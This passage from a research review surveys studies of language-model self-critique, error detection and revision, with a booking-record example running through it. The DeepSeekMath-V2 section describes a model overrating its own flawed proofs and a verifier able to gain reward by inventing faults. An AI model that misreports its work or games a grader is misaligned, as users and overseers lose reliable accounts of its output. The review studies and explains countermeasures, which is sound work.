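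On problems from a 2024 American maths competition, the smaller model's score rose from 56.7% to 66.4%. Training accounted for less than a point of that gain, and the critique loop accounted for the rest. Most of the larger model's gain came from training, which raised its first-attempt score from 72.1% to 77.7%. One round of critique added about two points. Practice at critique can apparently improve a model's first attempts, which leaves less for critique to correct.

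### DeepSeekMath-V2: a reward for honest self-assessment

A numerical answer is easy to mark, but a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and a proof has no such answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to judge whole proofs, then used it to train a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work.

The first step was a verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier had to list the faults in a proof and give it a score, and its reward was higher the closer its score came to the experts':

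reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof a 0 earns full reward even if the faults it lists do not exist. The researchers therefore added a second check, which they call meta-verification. Mathematicians rated the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers used these ratings to train a meta-verifier, a model that judges whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the 0.96 is the meta-verifier's own rating, and the verifier had been trained to increase the meta-verifier's ratings.

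The third step was the model that writes the proofs. At first, when it had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. It could repair faults that the verifier pointed out, but it was much less strict with itself. Shao and colleagues therefore split its reward, with 76% for the proof and 24% for the self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of own score × quality of own analysis

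The table shows what this pays if the analysis itself is of full quality. The proof score comes from the verifier.

| Proof score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model gets some credit for reporting that its proof has failed, but none if it presents the failed proof as correct. Its best strategy is to find and fix the faults before submitting the proof.

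As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. To create them, the researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the human scorers entirely.

For the hardest contest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs using analyses that had found faults. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 analyses, up to a maximum of 16 times. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its own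 proof.

This is strong evidence that training can make self-critique of proofs reliable enough to be useful. It is weaker evidence about which part of the training was responsible, because the contest scores also reflect thousands of analyses per problem. A travel agency would not run that many analyses on a booking record, but the reward would in principle work for booking records too, given a collection that people had checked.

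### Learning from critiques of an agent's steps

Agents often make mistakes in the middle of a task. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (October 2026), an agent first works through tasks in airline and retail customer service or in a simulated online shop. An expert model then reviews every step and, for each wrong one, writes a critique and the action the agent should have taken. Training keeps the mistake in the conversation and teaches the agent to produce the critique, then the better action.

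Suppose a travel agency's agent reserves seat 14A and is given only the corrected action, "reserve 14C". It might learn that row 14 has better seats on the other side. A critique would add that the customer asked for an aisle seat last week, so the agent could learn to check other customers' earlier requests too.

The study tested four models with up to 31 billion parameters. Training on critiques and corrected actions beat training on corrected actions alone in all eight combinations of model and setting, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. One small model gained 27 points in the online shop setting, and without that result the average would be 5.6. Training on critiques alone also beat training on corrected actions alone in all eight combinations. The trained agents write no critiques while they work, so the study supports using critiques as training material but does not test whether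 an agent should stop to criticise itself during a task.

In one case, the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, acted as its own expert. Training on its own critiques raised its success rate from 65.1% to 69.4% in customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% in the shop, but a second round lowered the customer-service result to 65.4%. This self-critique had a large advantage, because the expert could see the correct actions and the criteria for success. When the researchers withheld this information from the expert in customer service, the three smaller models scored 7.5 points lower on average, though still higher than before training. The researchers did not repeat this test with Gemma 4 31B as its own expert.

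### Tasks without an answer key

Nearly all of this training depends on somebody knowing the right answer. SCoRe and Double-Checker compare final answers with a key, SCRIT starts from correct solutions, and DeepSeekMath-V2 needed expert scores to start training. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used only the true answer as feedback when training on maths, because accurate critiques of individual steps were too hard to produce.

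Gains carry over to other subjects that have answer keys. Training on maths raised SCRIT's score on science questions from 52.8% to 61.4% when half of the solutions it judged were wrong. The improvement was uneven, and its score on the hardest science test fell slightly. On that same test, Double-Checker's smaller model rose from 20.7% to 44.4% after training mostly on maths. Each question has four options, so guessing should score about 25%. The model started below that, so part of its gain probably came from finishing answers in a usable form.

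Some answers take a lot of work to find. For example, judging a machine-learning research idea properly means running an experiment. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) used a trained critic to reward a model for promising ideas without running the experiments during training. The reward was still useful, most clearly in a graph-generation task. Running the critic more than 16 times on each idea added little.

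Writing tasks have no answer key, so in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained a critic using the revisions its critiques led to. The critic wrote several critiques of the same draft, and the same writer revised the draft under each. A judge model looked at the request, draft, critique and revision together. It gave a high score if the critique had identified a real weakness, the writer had acted on it, and that aspect of the text had improved. Training favoured the critiques with the best scores.

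A critic with 8 billion parameters trained in this way was more useful than an untrained one with 120 billion. Increasing the critic's size alone produced critiques that the judge rated higher, but the writer's revisions hardly improved. A larger writer made better use of the same critique. When the critic and writer were trained in turns, the writer's score on a writing test rose from 72.33 to 76.72.

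So training a critic can help even without reference answers, at least when the goal is text that a judge prefers. The judges in these tests were language models, both in training and in final scoring. Their preferences are reasonable evidence of structure and completeness, but weak evidence of factual accuracy. A judge without the fair's opening date could give a high score to a well-written itinerary for 18 March, even if the fair isn't open that day.

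## Why do models miss errors, especially their own?

A critic can miss an error or raise a false alarm, and a single accuracy figure does not show which it tends to do. Suppose a critic reviews 100 booking records, 10 of which contain an error. It flags 12 records, 6 of which contain an error.

```
recall           = wrong records flagged ÷ all wrong records   = 6 ÷ 10 = 60%
precision        = wrong records flagged ÷ all flagged records = 6 ÷ 12 = 50%
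false alarm rate = right records flagged ÷ all right records   = 6 ÷ 90 = 7%
```

The critic's verdict is correct for 90 of the 100 records, but a critic that approved everything would also be correct for 90. Many studies therefore report F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high. This critic's F1 is 55%.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. If only 1 record in 100 is wrong, and the critic's recall and false alarm rate stay the same, it flags 6 of the 10 wrong records in a set of 1,000 and 66 of the 990 right ones. Only 8% of its flags are correct. In most tests of critics, at least half of the items contain errors, so the precision figures are higher than the travel agency would see in practice.

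### How well do models detect errors?

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test, BIG-Bench Mistake. It contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, written by Google's PaLM 2. In one solution, PaLM 2 had to sort four words alphabetically. It left out "hypochlorite" in the fourth step but still gave the right list at the end. For four of the five kinds of puzzle, people marked the first mistake in each solution, and they almost always agreed with each other.

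Five models had to name the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time. Asking about every step separately helped models find mistakes but made them worse at recognising solutions with no mistakes. Tyen's group suspected that each extra question gave the model another chance to report an error.

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) presents ReaLMistake, a test with more realistic tasks than these puzzles, such as checking a claim against a source. Experts labelled 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. A later version of GPT-4 flagged errors in GPT-4's answers with a precision of 88% to 95%, but its recall was 59.5% on one task and about 12% on the other two. Human experts found 82% to 96% of the errors. Taking the majority of five verdicts did not help, which suggests that the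 model's misses were consistent.

A critic can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and other fields. Models were asked whether a solution was flawed and, if so, what the flaw was, and their answers were compared with experts' notes. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o judged solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 did, but named the error less often. The best model named the error in 69.1% of the flawed solutions.

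Some of the other 30.9% are differences of opinion rather than errors the best model overlooked. Even when the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the correct solution alongside the flawed one, its account of the first error matched the expert's in only 78.5% of cases. People also disagree with each other. The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40.1% of them, and human experts identified it in 26.4%.

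Weaker critics do worse mainly because they miss more errors. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), small open models missed errors in proofs at a rate 13.3 percentage points higher than frontier models, while the two groups' false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. *LSR-Ben* (2026) compared general language models with process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. The general models missed fewer errors but more often flagged a correct step that came before the real mistake.

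The best results on frontier models are now much better than any in the early tests. In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) had 12 models check medical physics calculations, such as the machine setting for a radiotherapy beam. Half of the calculations contained one planted error. Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on at most 4% of the correct calculations, whether they saw all the working or only the result. Most of the errors were large, but Nusrat estimates that a checker that did no calculation would catch only 37% of all the errors, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

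Four of the other seven models raised significantly more false alarms when they saw only the result. If 1% of calculations were wrong, at most 9% of these models' alarms would point to a real error. At that error rate, even a critic with 96.7% recall and a 4% false alarm rate would raise about four false alarms for every error it caught.

### Repair with the location given

Tyen's group also tested whether PaLM 2 could repair a solution when the location of the first mistake was known. They kept the steps before the mistake, had the model write a new version of the wrong step, and had it continue from there. If the new step was the same as the old one, the model tried again, up to eight times. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step.

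The correction rate below is the share of wrong answers that became right, and the corruption rate is the share of right answers that became wrong. Each cell shows the result for the true location, then for a random location.

| Puzzle | Correction rate (%) | Corruption rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5 / 11.8 | 11.1 / 15.6 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9 / 20.4 | 6.7 / 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 / 21.6 | 11.4 / 13.3 |
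| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0 / 10.6 | 0.0 / 8.9 |
| Matching brackets | 18.1 / 5.2 | 6.8 / 15.9 |

Knowing the location clearly helped. Tyen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is finding mistakes, not correcting them. But in four of the five puzzles, starting again from a random step achieved about half as many repairs, and even with the true location more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The corruption rates are rough, because there were only 45 right answers for most puzzles. (A right answer could still contain a mistake to repair, as in the solution that briefly lost "hypochlorite".)

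In this experiment the labels gave the location of the mistake, but a real critic has to find it. The researchers simulated critics of different quality and estimated that a critic needs to be right about 60% to 70% of the time for the repairs to be a net benefit. A small model they trained to find mistakes was right 6% to 38% of the time, depending on the puzzle. This fits Li's result that two models repaired fewer solutions when given their own guesses about the location.

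### Self-Correction Bench: the same error in two places

A model that fails to correct an error may lack the necessary knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these two cases by putting the same error in two places. The faulty text is either the beginning of the model's own answer, which the model then continues, or part of the user's message, which the model replies to. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message evidently had the knowledge to correct it in its own answer.

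One example gives 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The model stopped writing without correcting the error when the 3 was in its own answer, but when the 3 was in the user's message, it replied that the answer was 2 and suggested using a calculator.

The full test has 286 questions of this trivial kind, 1,313 solutions to grade-school maths problems in which GPT-4.1 had planted errors, and 448 solutions to harder problems with errors that language models had made unprompted. Tsui measured how often each model reached the right final answer in the two conditions, and defined the blind spot as

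blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's own answer ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its correction rate when errors are in its own answer rather than in a user's message. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 20% of those in its own answer has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had smaller blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4% respectively. The effect also appeared outside mathematics, with an average of 62.8% on logic and object-tracking puzzles from BIG-Bench Mistake.

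Tsui then added the word "Wait" to the end of the faulty answer and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. "But" and "However" helped less. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but did not start to do so without a cue. The cue might also make a model abandon a correct answer, but the experiment does not show how often, because every item in the test contained an error.

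The 64.5% figure should not be applied to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They had only a small blind spot, and some did slightly better on errors in their own answers than on errors from elsewhere. When the error was in its own answer, Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without reasoning, reached the right result in 4.5% of cases without reasoning, 79.3% when Tsui added "Wait", and 89.4% with reasoning.

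Moving an error into the user's message seems to help with only a small part of the errors that models make on their own. When Tsui did this with errors that models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have had the knowledge to catch more, since a model can also overlook an error in a user's message. A booking model that wrote €395 by a slip might notice it if the record came back in a new message, but it would still accept a date that it had learned wrongly.

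### Too few examples of correction

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training. Developers usually train models on polished answers, which don't show anyone making a mistake and correcting it. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", in several training datasets. The typical example had none in five ordinary datasets. In two large datasets of text by reasoning models, it had 30 in one and 170 in the other.

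To test this explanation, he trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. This cut its blind spot by 76.0%. On the grade-school problems, the blind spot had been 97.1%, so the model had recovered from at most 2.9% of the errors in its own answers. After training, it recovered from 36.3%. More than 98% of the examples came from subjects other than mathematics, so the model had probably learned to recheck its work rather than how to do the math.

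In a further experiment, Tsui recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B and a similar-sized Qwen model at the end of the faulty text and calculated the average difference between the two conditions. When he subtracted this difference while a model was processing an error in its own answer, the model usually corrected more errors. Changes of the same size in a random direction mostly had no such effect. "Wait" hardly altered this part of the models' activity, so it appears to trigger correction through a different mechanism.

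This is good evidence that practice at correction matters for errors a model can easily recognise. It is weaker evidence about the natural errors, most of which the models also missed when they appeared in a user's message.

The proof-checking study also raised the question of whether models lack the ability to find errors or have it and don't use it. Its researchers searched for prompts that would help the open model GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. They settled on 12, which they compare to a marking guide for human graders. Naming the kinds of error to look for gives a critic more direction than "Wait" does. But GPT-5 Mini had identified the errors used in the test, so a critic could be marked wrong for finding a real error that GPT-5 Mini had missed.

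### Preference for one's own text

Another possible explanation, that models are lenient towards their own writing, cannot account for the gap in Self-Correction Bench. The models had not written the planted errors, and the wording was identical in both conditions. Only the apparent speaker and the position in the conversation changed. Tsui could not separate the effects of these two changes, and limits his claim to the role in the conversation.

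ReaLMistake offers a better comparison, since one of its critics is the version of GPT-4 that wrote many of the answers. On the claim-checking task, GPT-4 found 6.8% of the errors in its own answers and 25.8% of those in Llama 2's. On a task about questions that might have no valid answer, it found 11.5% of its own errors and 45.2% of Llama 2's. Subtler errors in GPT-4's answers are an unlikely reason for these gaps, because Claude 3 Opus found a larger share of GPT-4's errors than of Llama 2's on both tasks. On the third task, writing maths problems, both critics did worse on GPT-4's answers, so the difficulty of the errors probably played a part.

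More recent evidence points the same way but is harder to interpret. In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about sound recordings step by step, then judge the steps in their own and each other's answers. Four of the six judged their own steps less accurately than other models' steps, and the gap was widest for the two best critics among them. Those two were also among the strongest at answering the questions, so their mistakes may have been harder to spot than those of weaker models. The comparison does not correct for this.

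Favouring one's own text when choosing between two outputs is different from overlooking a particular error. A model can favour its own text without recognising it as its own. If the agency asks its booking model to choose between the model's draft and a clerk's corrected version, the model may judge both by the same standards that led it to write the weaker one.

### False beliefs behind both the answer and the critique

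Another, simpler explanation for GPT-4's poor record in checking its own answers is that whatever led it to a wrong answer, such as a false belief, also led it to approve that answer later.

One routine radiotherapy calculation in MedPhysBench needs a correction because radiation weakens with the square of the distance from its source. Claude Sonnet 5.5 omitted the correction in 19 of its 20 calculations, and in 14 of 20 when it reasoned for longer. If it checked its work by redoing the calculation, it would usually repeat the omission and confirm the wrong number.

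A misleading detail in the question can have a similar effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added one to problems from a graduate economics exam without changing the correct answers, and accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points. The models still wrote complete explanations that matched their wrong answers, and they rated the altered problems no harder than the originals. The study concludes that errors have to be detected from outside the model, through a verified answer or an independent solver. That may be too pessimistic for reasoning models, which wavered between several wrong answers, while models without reasoning settled on one. Repeated sampling can detect this kind of disagreement.

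Models sometimes accept an error that they avoid in their own work, so false beliefs do not explain every miss. In a small additional test that Nusrat ran on the distance correction, GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations, but it was one of three weaker models that accepted 16 to 18 of the 20 worksheets that omitted it. Claude Opus 5.5 applied the correction in all 20 of its own calculations but accepted 6 of 20 wrong results when it saw only the final number.

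Both models had evidently learned about the correction. In a published example, omitting it made the result 3% too high, which looks plausible against a rough estimate. The most likely explanation is that the models did not redo the calculation as carefully when they were given an answer. That would also explain why a booking model could have learned this year's opening date and still pass a record based on last year's. In such cases, asking for the date without showing the record, as Chain-of-Verification does, should help unless the model has learned the wrong date.

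### The error depth hypothesis

In January 2026, Li proposed that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. According to this hypothesis, a weak model often makes arithmetic slips, which it can fix by rechecking its solution. A strong model makes few slips, so its remaining errors mostly come from misunderstanding the problem, which rereading the solution does not help correct.

The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. In Li's test, DeepSeek solved 94% of the school maths problems and fixed 16.7% of its wrong answers, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for Claude 3 Haiku. But DeepSeek had only 30 wrong answers, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two results.

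The gap was much wider after up to three rounds of checking and solving again, with 20.0% for DeepSeek, 67.9% for GPT-3.5 and 60.8% for Haiku. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, but the gap does not show that DeepSeek's errors were of a different kind. A model that often fails on problems it can solve will get many of them right if it tries again. A stronger model has already solved those problems, so its failures are mostly on problems it cannot solve or problems with a wrong answer key.

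To support the claim about the kind of error, Li had each model classify its own mistakes. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's. But a model that cannot find its mistake is a poor judge of the mistake's type, and Li acknowledges that people should check these labels. Haiku also does not fit the pattern, because only 37% of its errors were in calculation, yet in a single attempt it fixed a slightly larger share of its errors than GPT-3.5 did.

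The results of the strongest models in MedPhysBench also fit the hypothesis poorly. The test marked nine answers from the four best models as wrong, but four of these followed the official guidance on points that the questions had misstated or left open. Three of the five real errors were misplaced decimal points that made a radiation dose wrong by a factor of ten. These are shallow errors that a simple recalculation has a good chance of catching, though five errors are far too few to settle the matter.

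### How critiques themselves go wrong

Even when a critic flags a problem, it may flag the wrong one. In *Setting The Table with Intent*, Padmakumar, Chang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o propose columns for tables that compare research papers. The model then critiqued its proposal once and revised the columns in response. The researchers scored the revised columns by their similarity to those the papers' authors had used.

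When the critic could see the authors' columns, the score rose from 0.267 to 0.307. Without them, it fell to 0.263, a difference that could be chance. Adding example critiques to the prompt lowered it to 0.253. So GPT-4o could act on a useful critique but had trouble writing one. The score is a rough measure, because a different set of columns can be just as good as the authors'.

To find out what was wrong with the critiques, one of the researchers read 25 of those that GPT-4o had written without seeing the authors' columns:

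- Six were generic. One table was meant to compare the size and availability of datasets for training language models, and the critique asked for a column on the task each dataset was for. That is sensible advice for many tables about datasets but had little to do with the purpose of this one.
- Five contained faulty reasoning. One critique claimed that a column on applications overlapped with a column on open problems, and proposed merging them. Both columns were about the same technology, but one listed its uses and the other its difficulties.
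- Five contained factual errors. One critique complained that a table about energy systems in buildings did not cover the difficulties of using smart sensors. The table already had a column on exactly that, with smart sensors in its definition.

These counts come from one reader and a small sample, so they are a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does. Kamoi and colleagues found a related problem in the explanations critics gave in ReaLMistake. Open models often supported a correct verdict with wrong reasoning, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus sometimes did too.

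In the booking example, a critique with faulty reasoning might conclude that either the fare or the bag fee is a duplicate because both are charges for the same flight. The reviser would need to understand the charges to see the mistake. A factual error, such as a complaint that the record has no seat number, is easier to reject because the reviser only has to find 14A in the record.

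## When does revising after a critique help, and when does it harm?

Critique and revision can fix wrong outputs, but they can also introduce errors into correct ones. The critic in the earlier example reviewed 100 booking records, 10 of which contained an error, and flagged 6 wrong records and 6 correct ones. Suppose the reviser rewrites all 12, fixing 3 of the wrong records and introducing errors into 3 of the correct ones. The agency has paid for both steps and still has 90 correct records out of 100.

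Three numbers determine the result. The baseline accuracy *p* is 90%. The correction rate *c* is 3 out of 10, or 30%, and the corruption rate γ (gamma) is 3 out of 90, or 3.3%. Wrong outputs make up a share 1 − *p* of the total and revision fixes a share *c* of them. Right outputs make up a share *p*, and revision spoils a share γ of those. So

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*c* − *p*γ

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that this is exact accounting and not a theory about models. It holds for any set of outputs, provided that the same rule decides before and after revision whether an output is right. Rearranging it gives the condition under which revision helps:

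*c* > γ × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The multiplier *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is the number of right outputs for every wrong one. It is 3 at a baseline of 75% and 19 at a baseline of 95%. Since *c* cannot exceed 100%, a corruption rate above 1/19 (about 5.3%) guarantees a net loss at a baseline of 95%, however good the critic is at finding errors.

The table applies the rates from the booking example to 600 records at three baselines.

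| Baseline accuracy | Wrong records fixed | Right records spoiled | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 45 of 150 | 15 of 450 | 80.0% |
| 90% | 18 of 60 | 18 of 540 | 90.0% |
| 95% | 9 of 30 | 19 of 570 | 93.3% |

So if the agency switches to a better booking model and keeps the same reviewer, a useful review step can become harmful. The formula also counts every error equally, so an agency that loses more from a wrong total than from a wrong seat would have to give wrong totals more weight.

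How often a model fixes wrong answers and spoils right ones when revising depends on the whole set-up, not on the model alone. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading worked solutions by Mistral, a weaker model at this task. Llama fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The difference in initial accuracy explains only part of this contrast, because Llama also spoiled a much larger share of its right answers (27%) than Mistral did (6%).

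Giving a model extra material can also make it break more correct outputs when it revises. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them. When it also received helper text written by Mistral, it broke 100. Reitich included no failing programs in this experiment, so the helper text may have had benefits that the experiment could not detect.

### Repeated rounds

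If one round helps, it is tempting to run several. The simplest way to predict the result is a two-state model, in which every output is either right or wrong and each round moves a share *c* of the wrong ones to right and a share γ of the right ones to wrong:

next accuracy = (1 − γ) × current accuracy + *c* × (1 − current accuracy)

Accuracy stops changing when the two flows cancel out, which happens at

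settling level = *c* ÷ (*c* + γ)

For the booking example, the settling level is 0.30 ÷ 0.333, or 90%. Over the first three rounds, records that start at 75% accuracy rise to 80.0%, 83.3% and 85.6%, while those that start at 95% fall to 93.3%, 92.2% and 91.5%. Each round closes a share *c* + γ of the remaining distance to the settling level, here a third, so the starting accuracy affects how many rounds it takes to get close but not the level itself. A single round breaks even when the starting accuracy equals the settling level.

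Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this result and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated both rates from one round, and the curve they predicted from these was close to the accuracy measured over five rounds. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, it still ended at the same level. They call that level an upper bound, which is correct only for a model that starts below it. Their prompt asked the question again without requesting a critique, so the test supports the arithmetic more than it supports any method of critique.

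The weak point is the assumption that the rates stay the same. Problems differ in difficulty, so the early rounds may fix the easy errors and leave the hard ones. In Li's test, DeepSeek had fixed 20% of its wrong answers after one round and 20% after three. If it had fixed 20% of the remaining wrong answers each round, and fixed answers had stayed fixed, it would have reached 49%. The comparison is rough because it covers only 30 wrong answers, but the gap is large.

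The corruption rate can change as well. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a loop in which a model checks each of its answers and revises those it rejects. Over the rounds, the model became worse at recognising the right answers still in the loop. One would expect this from selection, because right answers that the model recognises leave early and the ones it misjudges remain. Revision still fixed more answers than it broke in these tests, but predictions based on first-round rates will tend to overstate how well later rounds work.

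### GPT-4 on 200 school maths problems

The best-known evidence that revision can do harm comes from Huang and colleagues. In 2023 they gave GPT-4 200 grade-school maths problems, and it solved 191. When they prompted it to review each answer and answer again, the number of correct answers fell to 183 after one round and 178 after two.

In another version, the researchers used the answer key to end the loop once an answer was right, so GPT-4 revised only its wrong answers. It reached 195 right answers within two rounds, without being shown where its mistakes were or what the correct answers were.

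Reitich used these totals to work out how many answers GPT-4 could have fixed and spoiled. Without the key, it spoiled eight more answers than it fixed. Nine answers were initially wrong, so it fixed between 0 and 9 and spoiled between 8 and 17. The corruption rate was therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, but the correction rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%. With the key, GPT-4 could not spoil right answers, so it fixed exactly four of the nine wrong ones.

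It is unclear from the totals whether the drop from 191 to 183 was due to chance. The same drop could come from eight spoiled answers and no fixed ones, which would be very unlikely by chance, or from 17 spoiled and nine fixed, which would not be unusual. The case for real harm rests on the other results, nearly all of which are also drops. For example, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Huang's group suggests that the wrong options in this test often look relevant to the question, and that asking for a review pushes the model towards one of them.

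The wording of the prompt probably contributed to the drop in accuracy. The older models were told to find problems with their answers, which implies that there are some. That was always true when an answer key was used to limit revision to wrong answers. Without the key, 191 of GPT-4's 200 answers were already correct. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0% with a prompt saying that the answer might be correct or incorrect, but only to 91.0% with a prompt to verify the answer and explain.

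Revision can also appear to help because the original instructions were unclear. Self-Refine tested writing with up to 30 given concepts, but its original instructions did not clearly say that the model had to use all of them. With those instructions, GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the concepts at first and 61.1% after revision. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement at the start, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% at first and 75.1% after revision.

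### Gains on problems that are easy to check

Kamoi and colleagues found no study up to 2024 in which prompting a model for feedback on its own work succeeded on general tasks. More recent results are better. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), without tools, answer keys or human feedback. Revision improved the models' average results on all six benchmarks.

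The gains were largest on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. The model receives a list of conditions, such as "x1 is true or x4 is false", and has to make each variable true or false so that every condition is met. As with Sudoku, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. On 234 problems, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro.

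For example, DeepSeek V3.1 solved 184 of the 234 problems at first. Revision fixed 34 of the 50 wrong answers and spoiled 1 of the 184 right ones, so *c* is 68% and γ is 0.5%. At this baseline the multiplier is 3.7, so a correction rate of 2% would have been enough to break even. The table gives the same calculation for DeepSeek's other tests. BIG-Bench Extra Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions, and only the multiple-choice ones without images are used here.

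| Test | Baseline accuracy (%) | Correction rate (%) | Corruption rate (%) | Correction rate needed to break even (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 78.6 | 68 | 0.5 | 2 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, open answers | 35.3 | 22 | 7 | 4 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple choice | 39.0 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5 | 17 | 63 | 10 |

When revising its answers on Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek changed nearly two thirds of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose from 13.5% to 20.0% because it had so few right answers to lose. This is weak evidence of self-correction, since guessing would also score around 20% if the questions have about five options each.

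Ease of checking seems to matter within BIG-Bench Extra Hard too. Stav's group had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate the benchmark's 23 tasks for how easy they are to check and how much reasoning they need. The average gain from revision correlated with both ratings (0.65 and 0.54, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Revision lowered the score by 4.3 points on film recommendations, which were rated low on both. The largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic puzzles, which got the top rating for reasoning but were rated harder to check than most tasks, so ease of checking doesn't fully explain the gains.

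Revising sometimes lowered individual models' scores. In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue 98.7% of the time, rather than selecting which clues to correct, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

In the SAT task, the revision prompt included an instruction to check the conditions one by one, while the first prompt included only an instruction to find values that satisfy them all. Adding the checking instruction to the first prompt might have produced part of the improvement without any revision, so the size of the gains from revision is somewhat uncertain.

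### Revising compared with answering again

Stav and colleagues compared revised answers with first answers. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, added a comparison that most studies lack, between revising the first answer and answering the question again without seeing it. They tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and ran each version ten times. They also had people answer and revise under the same instructions.

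Each of the 709 items in the mathematics task had a question, an answer that might be wrong, and four lines of reasoning. The model had to pick the reasoning that led to that answer. Revision was no better than answering again for any of the five models. For four of them the difference could be chance, but Claude scored slightly lower when it revised (80.9%) than when it answered again (82.9%). The newer GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 also lost a little accuracy between their first and second answers.

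The other main task was to read 908 film reviews and guess each reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. Revising made every model less accurate than answering again did, with an average squared error 8% to 29% higher. Part of the harm came from the prompt, which presented the earlier rating as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When the researchers told the models to revise only if they found a specific error, the harm shrank but did not disappear.

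Tao's group reports that on a third task, about the order of events, Claude scored 54.8% when it revised and 53.0% when it answered again. This difference is unlikely to be chance, although the group writes that no model gained significantly on the task.

People improved on all three tasks. Their average accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, and their squared error on the film ratings fell from 2.43 to 2.00. The average person started with a larger error than any of the models, which left more room to improve, but the best three people started at 1.60, about level with Claude, and still reached 1.21. However, nobody asked the people to answer again without seeing their first answer, so some of their gain might have come from a second look at the question.

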